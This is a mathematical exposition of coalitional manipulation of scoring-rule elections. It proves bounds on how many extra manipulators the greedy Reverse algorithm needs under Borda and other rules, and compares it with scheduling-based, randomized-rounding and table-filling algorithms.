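The order in which the manipulators vote can affect the result. In the three-candidate election from the previous section, a and b start with 15 points each, p finishes with 20, and manipulators of weights 2, 3 and 5 each give their weight in points to one rival. If the heaviest manipulator votes first, Reverse gives 5 points to a and then 3 and 2 to b, and all three candidates finish with 20. If the lightest votes first, a receives 2 points, b receives 3, and a, now the weaker rival, receives the remaining 5 and finishes with 22, so Reverse reports failure.

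In the version of their algorithm for general voting rules, Zuckerman and colleagues sort the manipulators from heaviest to lightest, and their proof for maximin relies on this order. They leave out the sorting for scoring rules because their proof for Borda doesn't need it.

Sorting does not remove the error either. Suppose a and b have 18 points each and the manipulators' weights are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, so p finishes with 24. Reverse gives each rival one 3 and then one 2, which takes both to 23. The last manipulator must then raise one of them to 25, so p loses. The coalition could have made p a co-winner by giving both 3s to one rival and all three 2s to the other.

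## Why does the greedy procedure need at most one extra manipulator under Borda?

In every unweighted example of the previous section, one extra ballot was enough for Reverse to succeed, and Zuckerman and colleagues proved that this is always true under the Borda rule. The idea behind the proof is simple, though Davies and colleagues call the full argument long and intricate. No coalition can keep the average score of the strongest rivals below a certain level. Reverse keeps this average as low as possible, so it can fail only by leaving the rivals' scores too spread out around the average. The spread is always small enough for one more ballot to make up for it.

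### A limit for every coalition

The counting argument that Betzler and colleagues used for two manipulators works for a coalition of any size. Any t rivals receive at least t(t−1)/2 points in total from each ballot, an average of (t−1)/2 each, even if they fill the last t places. So n ballots raise their average score by at least n(t−1)/2 and p's score by at most n(m−1). If p is still below their average, at least one of the t rivals is ahead of p, and the coalition has failed.

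This gives a lower bound on n*. Among all sets of t rivals, the t with the highest starting scores are the hardest to overtake. Let Lₜ be their average lead over p. Each ballot reduces this average lead by at most (m−1) − (t−1)/2, so

n* ≥ Lₜ / ((m−1) − (t−1)/2) for every t from 1 to m−1.

The counting bound, c, is the smallest number of manipulators that satisfies all these inequalities. If a tie counts as failure, every rival must finish at least one point behind p, so Lₜ + 1 replaces Lₜ.

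Any of these sets can be decisive. Suppose there are ten candidates and twelve voters. Six voters rank a first and b second, the other six rank b first and a second, and all twelve rank p third. Both rivals then lead p by 18 points. Two manipulators can give p 18 points, enough to tie with a if both rank a last, or with b if both rank b last. But each ballot has only one last place, so a and b together gain at least two points from the two ballots, and at least one of them stays ahead of p. For this pair the formula gives 18/8.5, or about 2.1, so the coalition needs at least three members. The formula gives only 2 for a alone, and no useful bound for all nine rivals together, because the other seven are far behind.

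### The set of strong rivals

The proof applies this limit to a set of rivals, G, built from the n+1 ballots that Reverse writes and the one it would write next. G starts with the rival or rivals who have the highest score before the manipulators vote. We then add every rival that any of these ballots ranks below a member of G, and repeat until no more rivals qualify.

In the seven-candidate election from the previous section, five strong rivals start with 18 to 22 points, a sixth rival has none, and p has 5. G initially contains the rival with 22. The first ballot ranks this rival last and brings all five strong rivals to 22 points. The second ballot ranks the five in some order and the third reverses it, so each of the other four is below the original leader on one of these two ballots and joins G. The sixth rival is directly below p on every ballot, so it never joins.

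Every ballot puts the g members of G in the last g places. If an outsider were in one of these places, some member would be ranked above it, and the outsider would have joined G. So each ballot gives G a total of 0+1+…+(g−1) points, the least that any ballot can give it. At every stage, the average score of G is therefore the lowest that any coalition with the same number of manipulators could achieve.

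No outsider finishes with more points than a member of G, because the next ballot would then rank the outsider below that member. So if p finishes ahead of all of G, it finishes ahead of every rival.

### No gap wider than one point

Next, we limit how far the highest rival's score can be above the average score in G. Zuckerman and colleagues show that when the members of G are listed by final score, neighbouring scores differ by at most one point. Their proof uses several lemmas that follow groups of closely spaced rivals from ballot to ballot, but working backwards from the final scores is quicker.

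Suppose there were a gap of two points or more, and let U be the members of G above it. Then every other rival, in G or not, finishes at least two points behind every member of U.

The last ballot that Reverse wrote ranked all of U below all the other rivals. Otherwise, some member of U would be directly above a rival outside U on that ballot. Reverse puts lower scores first, so before this ballot the member had at most as many points as that rival. The ballot would give the member exactly one point more than the rival, so the member would finish at most one point ahead, which contradicts the gap of two.

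This ballot gave every member of U fewer points than every other rival, so the gap was even wider before it. The same argument applies to each earlier ballot, so the members of U were at the bottom of every ballot and had the highest scores from the start. But then G would have started inside U and could never have grown beyond it, because no ballot ranks an outsider below a member of U. This contradicts G having members below the gap, so there is no such gap.

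The final scores of G are therefore most spread out when each is one point above the next, as in 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30. If G has g members, the highest score is then (g−1)/2 points above the average. Smaller gaps or ties bring the highest score closer to the average. Since G has at most m−1 members, the highest rival is at most (m−2)/2 points above the average of G.

### One more ballot

Suppose that n manipulators can make p win. After n ballots with p on top, p's score is at least the average score in G, because no n ballots could make this average lower than Reverse does.

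Ballot n+1 gives the members of G another (g−1)/2 points on average. After it, the highest rival is at most (g−1)/2 points above the new average. Compared with the average after n ballots, the highest rival is therefore at most

(g−1)/2 + (g−1)/2 = g−1 ≤ m−2

points up. But p, which was at or above the old average, has gained m−1 points from ballot n+1. It finishes at least one point ahead of every rival, which proves the theorem.

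The argument works under both tie-breaking conventions. If n manipulators can only get p a tie for first place, Reverse makes p the sole winner with n+1.

Zuckerman and colleagues define one set of rivals for n ballots and another for n+1, and prove that the second set's average score is at most (m−2)/2 points above the first's. This comparison is unnecessary if we use the set for n+1 ballots throughout, because those rivals also filled the last places on the first n ballots.

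### Why one extra manipulator can be necessary

Reverse needs the extra manipulator in the seven-candidate election, so the theorem cannot be strengthened to say that it never does. The table compares p with the five strong rivals, who make up G.

| Ballots added | Score of p | Average of G | Highest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 | 11 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | 23 | 26 | 26 |
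| 4 | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

After three ballots, p is still below the average, so no three manipulators can succeed. After four, p has passed the average but not the highest rival. Four better-chosen ballots leave all five strong rivals on 28, so under both tie-breaking conventions n* is 4 and Reverse's answer of five is one too many.

The table also shows in another way why one extra ballot is enough. Reverse can only fail unnecessarily while p is between the average of G and the highest rival, a range of at most (m−2)/2 points. Each ballot raises p by at least m/2 points relative to the average, so p can be in this range for at most one number of ballots. In the seven-candidate election, each ballot raises p by 4 points relative to the average, and the range is at most 2 points wide. p is 3 points below the average after three ballots, 1 point above it after four, and 5 points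 above it after five.

The infinite family of failures from the previous section shows that the range can reach its full width. In these elections, the rivals average m points at the start and 2m−2 after two ballots, which equals p's score. For every even m, Reverse leaves the highest-scoring rival m/2−1 points above p, which equals the limit of (m−2)/2.

### What a single run proves

The proof does not use the winning ballots of the n manipulators. It only needs p to have reached the average of G after n ballots, and this is guaranteed whenever n is at least c. So Reverse never needs more than c+1 manipulators, and

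c ≤ n* ≤ Reverse's answer ≤ c+1.

Each run of Reverse therefore gives a lower bound for that election, because if Reverse finds a coalition of r manipulators, no coalition smaller than r−1 can succeed. If c equals r, Reverse's answer is optimal.

Computing c requires sorting the rivals once and doing at most m−1 divisions. n* is always either c or c+1, but deciding which is NP-hard.

Reverse can miss a winning set of ballots only if the coalition has exactly n* members. Equivalently, Zuckerman and colleagues state that Reverse succeeds on any election that a smaller coalition could have won.

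The four-candidate election in which a, b and c start with 3, 4 and 5 points and p with none illustrates the certificate.

| Rivals | Average lead | Most that p can gain on their average per ballot | Manipulators needed if a tie is a success | Manipulators needed if a tie is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 5 | 3 | 5/3, so 2 | 6/3 = 2 |
| b and c | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5/2.5, so 2 | 5.5/2.5, so 3 |
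| a, b and c | 4 | 2 | 4/2 = 2 | 5/2, so 3 |

If a tie counts as failure, the bound is three, which proves that Reverse's answer is optimal without a search for a better pair of ballots. If a tie counts as success, the bound is two, which doesn't determine whether n* is two, as it is here, or three.

In other elections, Reverse uses the minimum number of manipulators and the counting bound is too low. Suppose three voters cast the ballots a, b, p, c; b, c, p, a; and c, a, p, b. Each rival has 3+2+0 = 5 points and p has 3. A single manipulator would raise p to 6, which leaves each rival room for one more point if ties count as success. The manipulator has to give the rivals 2+1+0 = 3 points, which equals their total room, so the counting bound is one. But whichever rival receives 2 points would beat p, so n* is two. Reverse finds two winning ballots, after which each rival has 7 points and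 p has 9.

The counting bound does not capture this obstacle because it only adds up points, while the manipulators cannot split a score between rivals. *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* uses the same situation, a single manipulator facing tied rivals, to show that averages can mislead. With 30 tied rivals, the ballot gives them 14.5 points on average, but one of them must receive 29. No method that compares its result only with such an average can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than the number of candidates.

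Davies and colleagues used the theorem to save work in their experiments. Once Reverse had found a coalition of r manipulators, they only had to determine whether r−1 were enough. If another heuristic found r−1 winning ballots, that number had to be optimal. Otherwise, they checked the counting condition for individual rivals and for all the rivals together, and called the constraint solver only if neither check ruled out r−1 manipulators.

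These two checks are weaker than the full counting bound. In the election with twelve voters, Reverse needs three manipulators. Neither check shows that two are too few, but applying the bound to the pair a and b does. A computer can run the check for every t with almost no extra computation, since the totals for t rivals follow from those for t−1.

### How much the proof gives away

The proof also bounds Reverse's error in points for a coalition of fixed size. Whatever ballots the coalition casts, the highest rival's final score is at least the lowest possible average of G. Under Reverse, that score is at most (m−2)/2 points above this average, and so at most (m−2)/2 points higher than under the best ballots. If n manipulators can make p win by more than (m−2)/2 points, Reverse also wins with n and doesn't need the extra manipulator.

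In the inequality for ballot n+1, the average rises by the full (m−2)/2 only if G contains every rival. The highest rival ends up (m−2)/2 above the new average only if the same ballot leaves the rivals' scores at consecutive integers. p's guaranteed margin shrinks to one point only when both happen.

Reverse tends to prevent this combination because it levels the rivals' scores. A ballot produces a staircase if the rivals were level before it. If they were level after n ballots, the highest rival's score equalled the average, so p had already caught or passed every rival. If the rivals instead formed a staircase after n ballots, ballot n+1 levels them, and the highest rival's score is then no higher than the average.

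The seven-candidate election is an example. After four ballots, the strong rivals average 28 points. The highest rival can have at most 28+2+2 = 32 points after the fifth ballot, by the inequality, and p has 35. All five strong rivals finish on 30, so p wins by five points rather than the three that the proof guarantees for a set of five rivals.

Whether Reverse fails can also depend on a few points in the starting scores. If p had started the same election with 7 points instead of 5, it would have had 31 points after four ballots, one more than the highest rival, and Reverse would have found the smallest coalition.

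### The theorem for weighted votes

Zuckerman and colleagues prove the theorem for weighted votes and obtain the unweighted result by setting all the weights to one. Suppose a coalition can make p win. Then Reverse makes p win if additional manipulators join whose total weight is at least that of the original coalition's heaviest member. This weight can come from one additional manipulator or several lighter ones.

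The construction of G stays the same, and its members still fill the last g places on every ballot. A ballot of weight w gives them w times as many points as before, so a coalition of total weight W raises their average by W(g−1)/2. No other ballots with the same weights could raise it by less. So if the original coalition can make p win, p's score is at least G's average without the extra weight.

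The final scores can now be further apart, because in the argument about U, a member directly above another rival gains w points on that rival instead of one. Neighbouring scores in G can therefore differ by as much as v, the heaviest weight in the enlarged coalition, and the highest rival can be v(g−1)/2 points above the average.

Let x be the total extra weight. It raises the average of G by x(g−1)/2, so the highest rival finishes at most

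(x+v)(g−1)/2

points above the average without the extra weight. Now x is at least the heaviest weight in the original coalition, and no single newcomer can weigh more than all the newcomers together. So v is at most x, and the expression is at most x(m−2). Since p gains x(m−1) points from the extra ballots, it wins.

The inequality even proves slightly more than the theorem. If no newcomer is heavier than the coalition's heaviest member, v is the weight of that member. It is then enough for (x+v)(m−2)/2 to be at most x(m−1), which simplifies to

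x ≥ v(m−2)/m.

With three candidates, an extra manipulator with a third of the heaviest weight is enough. In the last example of the previous section, the manipulators have weights 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and Reverse leaves p with 24 points, one behind the stronger rival. The theorem guarantees success with an extra weight of 3, but the inequality requires only 1. An extra manipulator of weight 1 gives 2 points to p and 1 to the weaker rival, so p wins with 26 points against 25 and 24.

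This improvement shrinks toward zero as the number of candidates m grows, because the fraction (m−2)/m approaches one. It makes no difference for unweighted votes, because the coalition can only add whole manipulators.

The usefulness of the weighted guarantee depends on who could join the coalition. If one shareholder has 100 votes and every other manipulator has one, the theorem requires another 100 votes, even though the rest of the coalition may have far fewer in total. *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* describes this need for assumptions about the newcomers' weights as problematic. A coalition that cannot recruit must rely on the limit in points, which is v(m−2)/2 for weighted votes.

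According to Zuckerman and colleagues, Procaccia and Rosenschein's earlier analysis of the procedure gave a much looser bound and no corresponding result for unweighted coalitions.

The guarantee of one extra manipulator also extends to a setting where p doesn't have to come first in the vote. *Strategic Voting in the Context of Negotiating Teams* (Schmerler and Hazon, 2021) studies a team that ranks possible outcomes by the Borda rule before negotiating with another party. It gives an efficient algorithm that makes p the negotiated outcome with at most one manipulator more than necessary.

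## What is guaranteed for scoring rules other than Borda?

The proof that Reverse needs at most one extra manipulator relies on Borda's equal spacing, where moving a rival down one place on a ballot lowers its score by exactly one point. Under other scoring rules the spacing can be uneven, and the best general guarantee known is weaker. Xia and colleagues translated the manipulators' problem into one about scheduling jobs on machines, which gave them an efficient algorithm that needs at most m−2 extra manipulators under any scoring rule. Ties count as success throughout this section.

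### Rivals as jobs, positions as machines

In the scheduling problem, several machines process several jobs, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. The machines differ only in speed, like the computers in an example from *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020). A machine of speed s does s units of work per unit of time. It can process only one job at a time, and no job can be on two machines at once. Some versions allow preemption, which means interrupting a job and resuming it later, possibly on another machine.

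A ballot has the same two restrictions, because each position holds one candidate and each candidate has one position. If p is first and a rival is in position i, p gains α₁−αᵢ points on that rival. We can therefore treat each rival as a job, its lead over p as the amount of work, and position i as a machine of speed α₁−αᵢ, which makes last place the fastest machine. Each ballot runs all the machines for one unit of time, and p has caught up with every rival once all the jobs are finished. Rivals that start level with p or behind it are jobs with no work.

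Xia and colleagues illustrate this with a Borda election in which four voters cast the ballots a, p, b, c; b, a, p, c; c, b, a, p; and a, b, c, p. The rivals a, b and c have 9, 8 and 4 points, and p has 3, so they lead p by 6, 5 and 1. The machines for second, third and fourth place have speeds 1, 2 and 3.

### What divisible ballots can achieve

The problem becomes easy if the manipulators can cast divisible ballots, imaginary ballots that each manipulator can split between rankings, such as 60 percent for one and 40 percent for another. In scheduling terms, jobs can then switch machines at any moment, and efficient algorithms for this version have long been known.

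In the example, a and b together lead p by 11 points. Each ballot can reduce this combined lead by at most 3+2 = 5 points, by placing a and b in the last two places. The coalition therefore needs at least 11/5 ballots, and the following schedule achieves this bound.

| Amount cast | Ranking | Lead of a | Lead of b | Lead of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | start | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 8/5 | p, c, b, a | 6/5 | 9/5 | −3/5 |
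| 3/5 | p, c, a, b | 0 | 0 | −6/5 |

The same reasoning gives a lower bound for any group of rivals, and the largest of these bounds is always achievable. *New Support Size Bounds for Integer Programming* (2023) uses this formula for the scheduling problem. For each t, we divide the total work of the t longest jobs by the total speed of the t fastest machines. The largest result is the time needed. In the example, the three values are 6/3 = 2, 11/5 and 12/6 = 2.

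Under the Borda rule, these are exactly the fractions in the counting bound c. So c is the number of manipulators that would be enough if their ballots were divisible, and indivisibility is the only reason n* can exceed c.

The level algorithm, a greedy method, also finds the best schedule. At every moment, it puts the job with the most remaining work on the fastest machine, the next on the second fastest, and so on. In the example, a and b are tied after one ballot, each 3 points ahead of p. From then on they share the two fastest machines equally, so p gains 2.5 points per ballot on each of them and catches up after another 6/5 ballots, which again gives a total of 11/5.

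Xia and colleagues point out that Reverse is effectively the level algorithm with changes allowed only between whole ballots. So the greedy principle is optimal for divisible ballots under every scoring rule, and Reverse errs only because it must use one ranking for each whole ballot.

*The Geometry of Coalition Power* analyzes divisible ballots using majorization, which compares how unevenly two lists of numbers spread the same total. For every scoring rule, divisible ballots can give the rivals a list of totals exactly when the list meets two conditions. Its sum must equal the sum of the scores available to the rivals across all ballots. For every t, its t largest entries must also add up to no more than the sum of the t highest available scores from each ballot.

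The paper also claims, incorrectly, that under Borda and similar rules, whole ballots can produce every list of whole numbers that meets these conditions. With three rivals and one manipulator, the list 1, 1, 1 meets the conditions, but a ballot that gives the rivals 2, 1 and 0 points cannot produce it. The claim would also imply an efficient way to decide Borda manipulation, which is NP-hard. The paper mainly studies how many members of a winning committee a coalition can replace, and it gives no new bound on the number of extra manipulators.

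### Rounding up to whole ballots

We can still use a schedule for divisible ballots by rounding it up to whole ballots. This is always safe because an extra ballot with p on top cannot increase any rival's lead. The schedule in the table uses the ranking p, c, b, a for 8/5 of a ballot and p, c, a, b for 3/5. Rounding up gives two ballots with the first ranking and one with the second. This total of three is optimal, since even divisible ballots require more than two.

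In general, let w be the number of ballots needed if ballots could be divided, and let r be the number of different rankings in the schedule. Rounding adds less than one ballot per ranking, so the total is a whole number below w+r, which means it is at most ⌈w⌉+r−1. Since n* is at least ⌈w⌉, the coalition needs at most r−1 more manipulators than n*.

The guarantee thus depends on finding an optimal schedule with few rankings. The level algorithm suits this poorly because it can change the ranking up to (m−1)(m−2)/2 times. Xia and colleagues instead use an algorithm by Gonzalez and Sahni that changes the ranking at most m−2 times, and so uses at most m−1 rankings. With ten candidates, the maximum falls from 36 changes to 8. The resulting bound is m−2 extra manipulators.

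Xia and colleagues round in a slightly different way that also works for weighted votes. They divide the schedule among the manipulators, so that a manipulator of weight 2 covers two units of time. If the ranking changes during a manipulator's share, the manipulator casts, with full weight, the ranking that takes up most of the share. For each other ranking in the share, the algorithm adds a new manipulator whose weight equals the time spent on that ranking.

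Suppose two manipulators of weights 1 and 6/5 use the schedule in the table. The first casts p, c, b, a. The second's share has weight 3/5 on each of two rankings, so it also casts p, c, b, a, and a newcomer of weight 3/5 casts p, c, a, b. A newcomer never needs more than half the weight of the heaviest manipulator, because a manipulator would itself have cast any ranking that took up more than half of its share. The weighted Borda theorem requires newcomers with at least as much total weight as the heaviest manipulator, but it doesn't need as many as m−2 newcomers.

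The bound is more useful when there are few candidates relative to the size of the smallest coalition. With five candidates and a smallest coalition of 1,000, it allows three extra manipulators, which hardly matters. With 128 candidates and a smallest coalition of nine, which is about the average in the random elections that Davies and colleagues solved exactly, it allows 126 extra manipulators.

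The correspondence also led to a correction in scheduling theory. Since the manipulators' problem is NP-complete for the artificial rule that Xia and colleagues designed, the scheduling problem is also NP-complete if jobs can switch machines only at whole-number times. Michael Pinedo had claimed in a textbook that an efficient method for machines of equal speed extends to machines of different speeds. After an exchange with Pinedo, Xia and colleagues concluded that the claim was wrong.

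### Why this technique cannot do better

Two constructions by Xia and colleagues show that this approach cannot guarantee better than m−2. The first shows how many more manipulators may be needed when ballots must be whole than when they can be divided.

With four candidates, its score vector is (23, 23, 22, 0). Twelve voters cast ballots that leave each rival 8 points ahead of p. A ballot with p on top gains p 23 points on the rival in last place, 1 point on the rival in third place and nothing on the rival in second place. One divisible ballot is enough to close the gap. If it is split equally so that each rival is second on one part, third on another and last on the other, p gains 23/3 + 1/3 = 8 points on each of them.

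Two whole ballots are not enough, because at least one rival is never last, and p gains at most 2 points on that rival. Three are enough if each puts a different rival last. The construction works for any number of candidates m, where one divisible ballot is enough but m−1 whole ballots are needed. So no algorithm can guarantee that it will always use fewer than m−2 ballots more than the divisible minimum, but under Borda the difference is never more than one.

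The second construction shows that better rounding cannot get closer to n* for any algorithm whose output includes every ranking from an optimal divisible solution. It uses the score vector (m+2, 1, 0, …, 0), and every rival leads p by m points.

A single manipulator is enough. Any ballot that ranks p first gives p a gain of m+1 points on the rival in second place and m+2 on all the others, so p wins outright. If ballots can be divided, slightly less than one ballot is enough, and an algorithm that searches for the best divisible solution will aim to use only that much. The minimum is m(m−1)/(m²+m−3), or 12/17 of a ballot with four candidates. Xia and colleagues give (m−1)/m, which is correct only for three candidates, but their conclusion does not depend on it.

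To achieve this minimum, the coalition cannot waste any points, so p must gain exactly m points on every rival. All the rivals must therefore spend the same amount of time in second place, which requires at least m−1 rankings, one for each rival. When the algorithm turns these fractions into whole ballots, it uses at least m−1 manipulators (nine if there are ten candidates) where one would have been enough.

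Reverse stops after its first ballot in this election, because p is already winning. An algorithm that rounded a divisible solution and then discarded unnecessary ballots would also succeed with one ballot. The theorem does not cover such an algorithm, but that doesn't show that the algorithm has a better guarantee. Xia and colleagues left open whether any efficient algorithm can always succeed with fewer than m−2 extra manipulators under all scoring rules.

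### When Reverse is exact

Reverse can be used with any scoring rule. Under k-approval, which includes plurality and veto, it always finds the smallest coalition. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor credit the efficient solution for these rules to Zuckerman and colleagues, and Xia and colleagues derive it from scheduling on machines of equal speed.

Each k-approval ballot with p on top lowers the leads of the m−k rivals in the last m−k places by one point and leaves the other leads unchanged. So if n manipulators can succeed, two conditions must hold:

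- No rival leads p by more than n points.
- The positive leads add up to at most n(m−k).

These conditions are also sufficient, because a greedy ballot preserves them for the remaining n−1 manipulators. At most m−k rivals can lead by exactly n points, or the total would exceed n(m−k). Reverse puts all of them in the last m−k places, so no lead exceeds n−1 afterwards. If at least m−k rivals were ahead of p, the total also falls by m−k, to at most (n−1)(m−k). If fewer were ahead, each of their leads is now at most n−1, so the total is again at most (n−1)(m−k). Repeating this for all n ballots brings every lead to zero or below.

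The size of the smallest coalition is therefore either the largest lead or the sum of the positive leads divided by m−k and rounded up, whichever is larger. With four candidates and leads of 6, 5 and 1 under 2-approval, both are 6. The size equals the largest lead under plurality and the sum of the positive leads under veto, which explains the two simple formulas in the first section.

Schmerler and Hazon found a similar division in their negotiation setting, where coalitional manipulation can be solved efficiently for every approval rule of this kind but is hard for Borda.

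### How far Reverse can fall short

Greedy ballots stop being exact once the last two places have different values and the places above them all share one value. The table shows how Reverse misses the only successful plan in Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's example, with the vector (3, 3, 1, 0) and two manipulators. Each ballot gains the preferred candidate p 3 points on the rival in last place and 2 on the rival in third place.

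| Ballots added | Leads under Reverse | Leads with the best pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 0, 3 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −2, −1, −2 | not needed |

Two reductions of 2 exactly remove the strongest rival's lead of 4, and one reduction of 3 exactly removes each lead of 3. Reverse instead applies a reduction of 3 to the lead of 4, leaving a lead of 1 that it can remove only with a much larger reduction than necessary.

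Reverse needs only one extra manipulator here, as under Borda. But the waste grows when there are more rivals. For example, suppose there are 13 candidates and the rule gives 3 points for each of the first eleven places, 1 for the twelfth and 0 for the last. Four rivals lead p by 4 points and eight lead by 3, which is possible with 18 voters. Eight manipulators can succeed if they put each of the four strongest rivals second-last twice and each of the others last once. No smaller coalition can, because the leads total 40 points and each ballot removes at most 5.

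Reverse always puts the two strongest remaining rivals in the last two places.

| Ballots | Leads of the rivals in the last two places | Their leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 3–6 | eight leads of 3 | four of 0 and four of 1 |
| 7 | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| 8–10 | six leads of 1 | −2 or −1 |

Reverse needs ten ballots, two more than necessary. Multiplying the number of rivals of each kind by the same factor also multiplies the number of extra manipulators by that factor. With 120 rivals, Reverse needs 100 manipulators where 80 are enough. So no fixed number of extra manipulators is enough for Reverse under this rule, and its error can reach a sixth of the number of rivals. The dynamic programming algorithm of Hemaspaandra and Schnoor still finds the smallest coalition efficiently, because the rule's vectors contain only three distinct scores.

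In 2010, Xia and colleagues asked what additive guarantee Reverse gives for scoring rules in general, and there appears to be no published answer. The 13-candidate example shows that any such guarantee must grow with the number of candidates. The Borda proof, with a few changes, gives an upper limit.

Let δ be the largest difference between neighbouring scores on a ballot, excluding first place. As under Borda, the set G of strong rivals fills the last g places on every ballot, so no coalition of the same size could give G a lower average score. If n manipulators can succeed, p's score is therefore at least this average after n of Reverse's ballots.

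The argument about gaps also still works. A rival ranked directly above another on a ballot now gains up to δ points on it instead of one, so neighbouring scores in G differ by at most δ. The highest rival is then at most δ(g−1)/2 points above the average. On each additional ballot, p gains α₁−αₘ points on whichever member of G is ranked last. This difference is at least δ, so p gains at least δ/g on the average of G. After g(g−1)/2 additional ballots, p has gained the required δ(g−1)/2.

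Reverse needs at most (m−1)(m−2)/2 extra manipulators under any scoring rule, because G has at most m−1 members. For ten candidates, this bound is 36, compared with 8 for the scheduling algorithm. The bound is crude because it counts only the points that p gains on the rival in last place. Under Borda, counting all the points lowers the bound to one extra manipulator. The same bound holds if Borda is modified to give a bonus for first place, since the bonus only increases p's gains.

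The worst case for Reverse over all scoring rules therefore lies between a sixth of the number of rivals and this quadratic limit. It is unknown whether Reverse has a better or worse guarantee than the scheduling algorithm.

### Guarantees for the margin

Keller and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any scoring rule. For a coalition of fixed size, they bound how far the strongest rival's final score can exceed what it would be under the best possible ballots. If this excess is at most f points, the algorithm finds winning ballots whenever p could have won by f points or more.

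Divisible ballots alone cannot give this kind of guarantee. In the earlier Borda example, where a single manipulator faces 30 tied rivals, one rival receives 29 points instead of the average of 14.5.

Keller and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing complete sets of scores instead. For each rival, they consider every set of scores the coalition could give it without pushing its final score above a chosen limit. In their six-candidate election, the rivals start with 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 points, and two manipulators can bring everyone to 10. The strongest rival therefore has room for 3 points, so its possible pairs of scores are 0+0, 0+1, 1+1, 0+2, 0+3 and 1+2.

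The algorithm then proceeds in four steps:

1. It assigns fractions to these sets so that each rival's fractions add up to one and the coalition uses every score the right number of times overall. It looks for the lowest limit at which this is possible. In the example, the strongest rival gets 0+3 with a fraction of about 0.7 and 1+2 with about 0.3.
2. It draws one complete set for each rival at random, using the fractions as probabilities.
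3. The draws may use some scores too often and others too rarely. The algorithm therefore lists all the drawn scores from highest to lowest and replaces them in order with the scores that the n manipulators actually have to give.
4. It arranges the scores into ballots, which is always possible according to a theorem by Davies and colleagues.

With one manipulator and 30 tied rivals, each set contains just one score. Any limit that rules out 29 points leaves no rival to take that score, so the first step already finds the correct limit. The number of possible sets can be enormous, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them all because it uses a method for linear programmes that only needs a quick way to find a violated condition. Finding one here is a variant of the knapsack problem.

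The third step causes the loss. Because the draws for different rivals are independent, errors in opposite directions largely cancel. With high probability, no score has to move up by more than about √(m log m) places. The strongest rival's final score is then higher than under the best possible ballots by at most n times the largest difference between two scores that many places apart in the vector. Under Borda, the loss is at most a constant times n√(m log m) points.

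Reverse loses at most (m−2)/2 points under Borda, however large the coalition is. The guarantee of Keller and colleagues is therefore stronger only for small coalitions in elections with many candidates, when n is well below √(m/log m). Their proof uses a constant of at least 2. With a constant of 2, their guarantee for two manipulators is stronger than Reverse's only when there are at least about 380 rivals, and larger coalitions require even more rivals.

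Under other rules, the guarantee is most useful when the scores in the vector decline gradually. If they drop sharply at one point, as in (23, 23, 22, 0), the loss from moving up a few places can be almost the full value of a ballot. Under k-approval, the possible loss is one point per manipulator, although Reverse loses nothing.

The algorithm can still be informative where its guarantee is weak. The strongest rival's score cannot fall below the limit from the first step, whatever ballots the coalition casts. If the algorithm's ballots hold the strongest rival to this limit, they are optimal, and if the limit is above p's final score, the coalition cannot succeed.

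Keller and colleagues extend the method to weighted votes by replacing n with the coalition's total weight, provided the weights are not too large compared with the size of the election. For arbitrary weights, the strongest rival's final score can be higher by an additional small percentage that the user chooses in advance. In 2008, Brelsford and colleagues gave a percentage guarantee for weighted votes, but only for a fixed number of candidates.

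## Does it help to place scores one at a time?

Reverse completes each ballot before it starts the next. Davies and colleagues dropped this restriction in 2010. They treat the coalition's ballots as a table, with a row for each manipulator and a column for each candidate, and fill in the scores in any order. Their two procedures, Largest Fit and Average Fit, avoid the failures of Reverse described so far, with one exception. But Largest Fit can need arbitrarily many extra manipulators, and nobody has proved a limit on how many Average Fit needs.

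### Why the order of the rows doesn't matter

A candidate's total depends only on the scores in its column, but each row has to be a valid ballot, with every score appearing exactly once. A procedure that fills the table in any order can easily break this rule, for example by putting two 2s in the same row.

Such a table has n entries in every column and n copies of each score. Davies and colleagues proved that we can always rearrange the entries within their columns so that every row is a valid ballot. This doesn't change any column's total.

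The following table shows the scores that three manipulators give to four rivals, a, b, c and d. It omits the column for p because that column contains only 4s.

| Row | As filled (a, b, c, d) | Rearranged (a, b, c, d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3, 2 |
| Total | 6, 5, 5, 2 | 6, 5, 5, 2 |

To build the first ballot, we pick one entry from each column so that all the picks are different. Some early picks make this impossible. If we take the 3 from a and the 1 from b, every entry in c repeats an earlier pick, because c contains only 3, 1 and 1. The picks 3, 2, 1 and 0 work.

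Suitable picks always exist. The table contains nj copies of any j scores, and a column has only n entries, so these copies occupy at least j columns. This is the condition in Hall's marriage theorem (1935), which guarantees that we can match each score with a different column that contains it. There are as many scores as columns, so the matching uses every column once and gives a valid ballot. We then remove the matched entries, which leaves n−1 copies of each score and n−1 entries in each column, and repeat the argument until the table is empty. Efficient algorithms for finding such matchings are well known, so a computer can do the whole rearrangement quickly.

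The proof uses only the number of copies of each score, not the score's size, so it holds for every scoring rule as long as we treat equal scores for different positions as different entries. Keller and colleagues' algorithm uses this theorem in its last step.

The argument fails for weighted votes because the value of an entry then depends on its row. For example, moving a 3 from a manipulator of weight 1 to one of weight 2 turns 3 points into 6. Keller and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to extend the two procedures to weighted votes.

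The theorem doesn't give the coalition any new outcomes, since every set of valid ballots already forms such a table, but it does simplify the task. The coalition has n copies of each score and must give every rival n scores without exceeding any rival's room.

### Packing scores into rivals

This task resembles bin packing, in which objects of various sizes must fit into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. The scores are the objects, the rivals are the bins, and a rival's room is its bin's capacity. But here the capacities differ, and each bin must hold exactly n objects.

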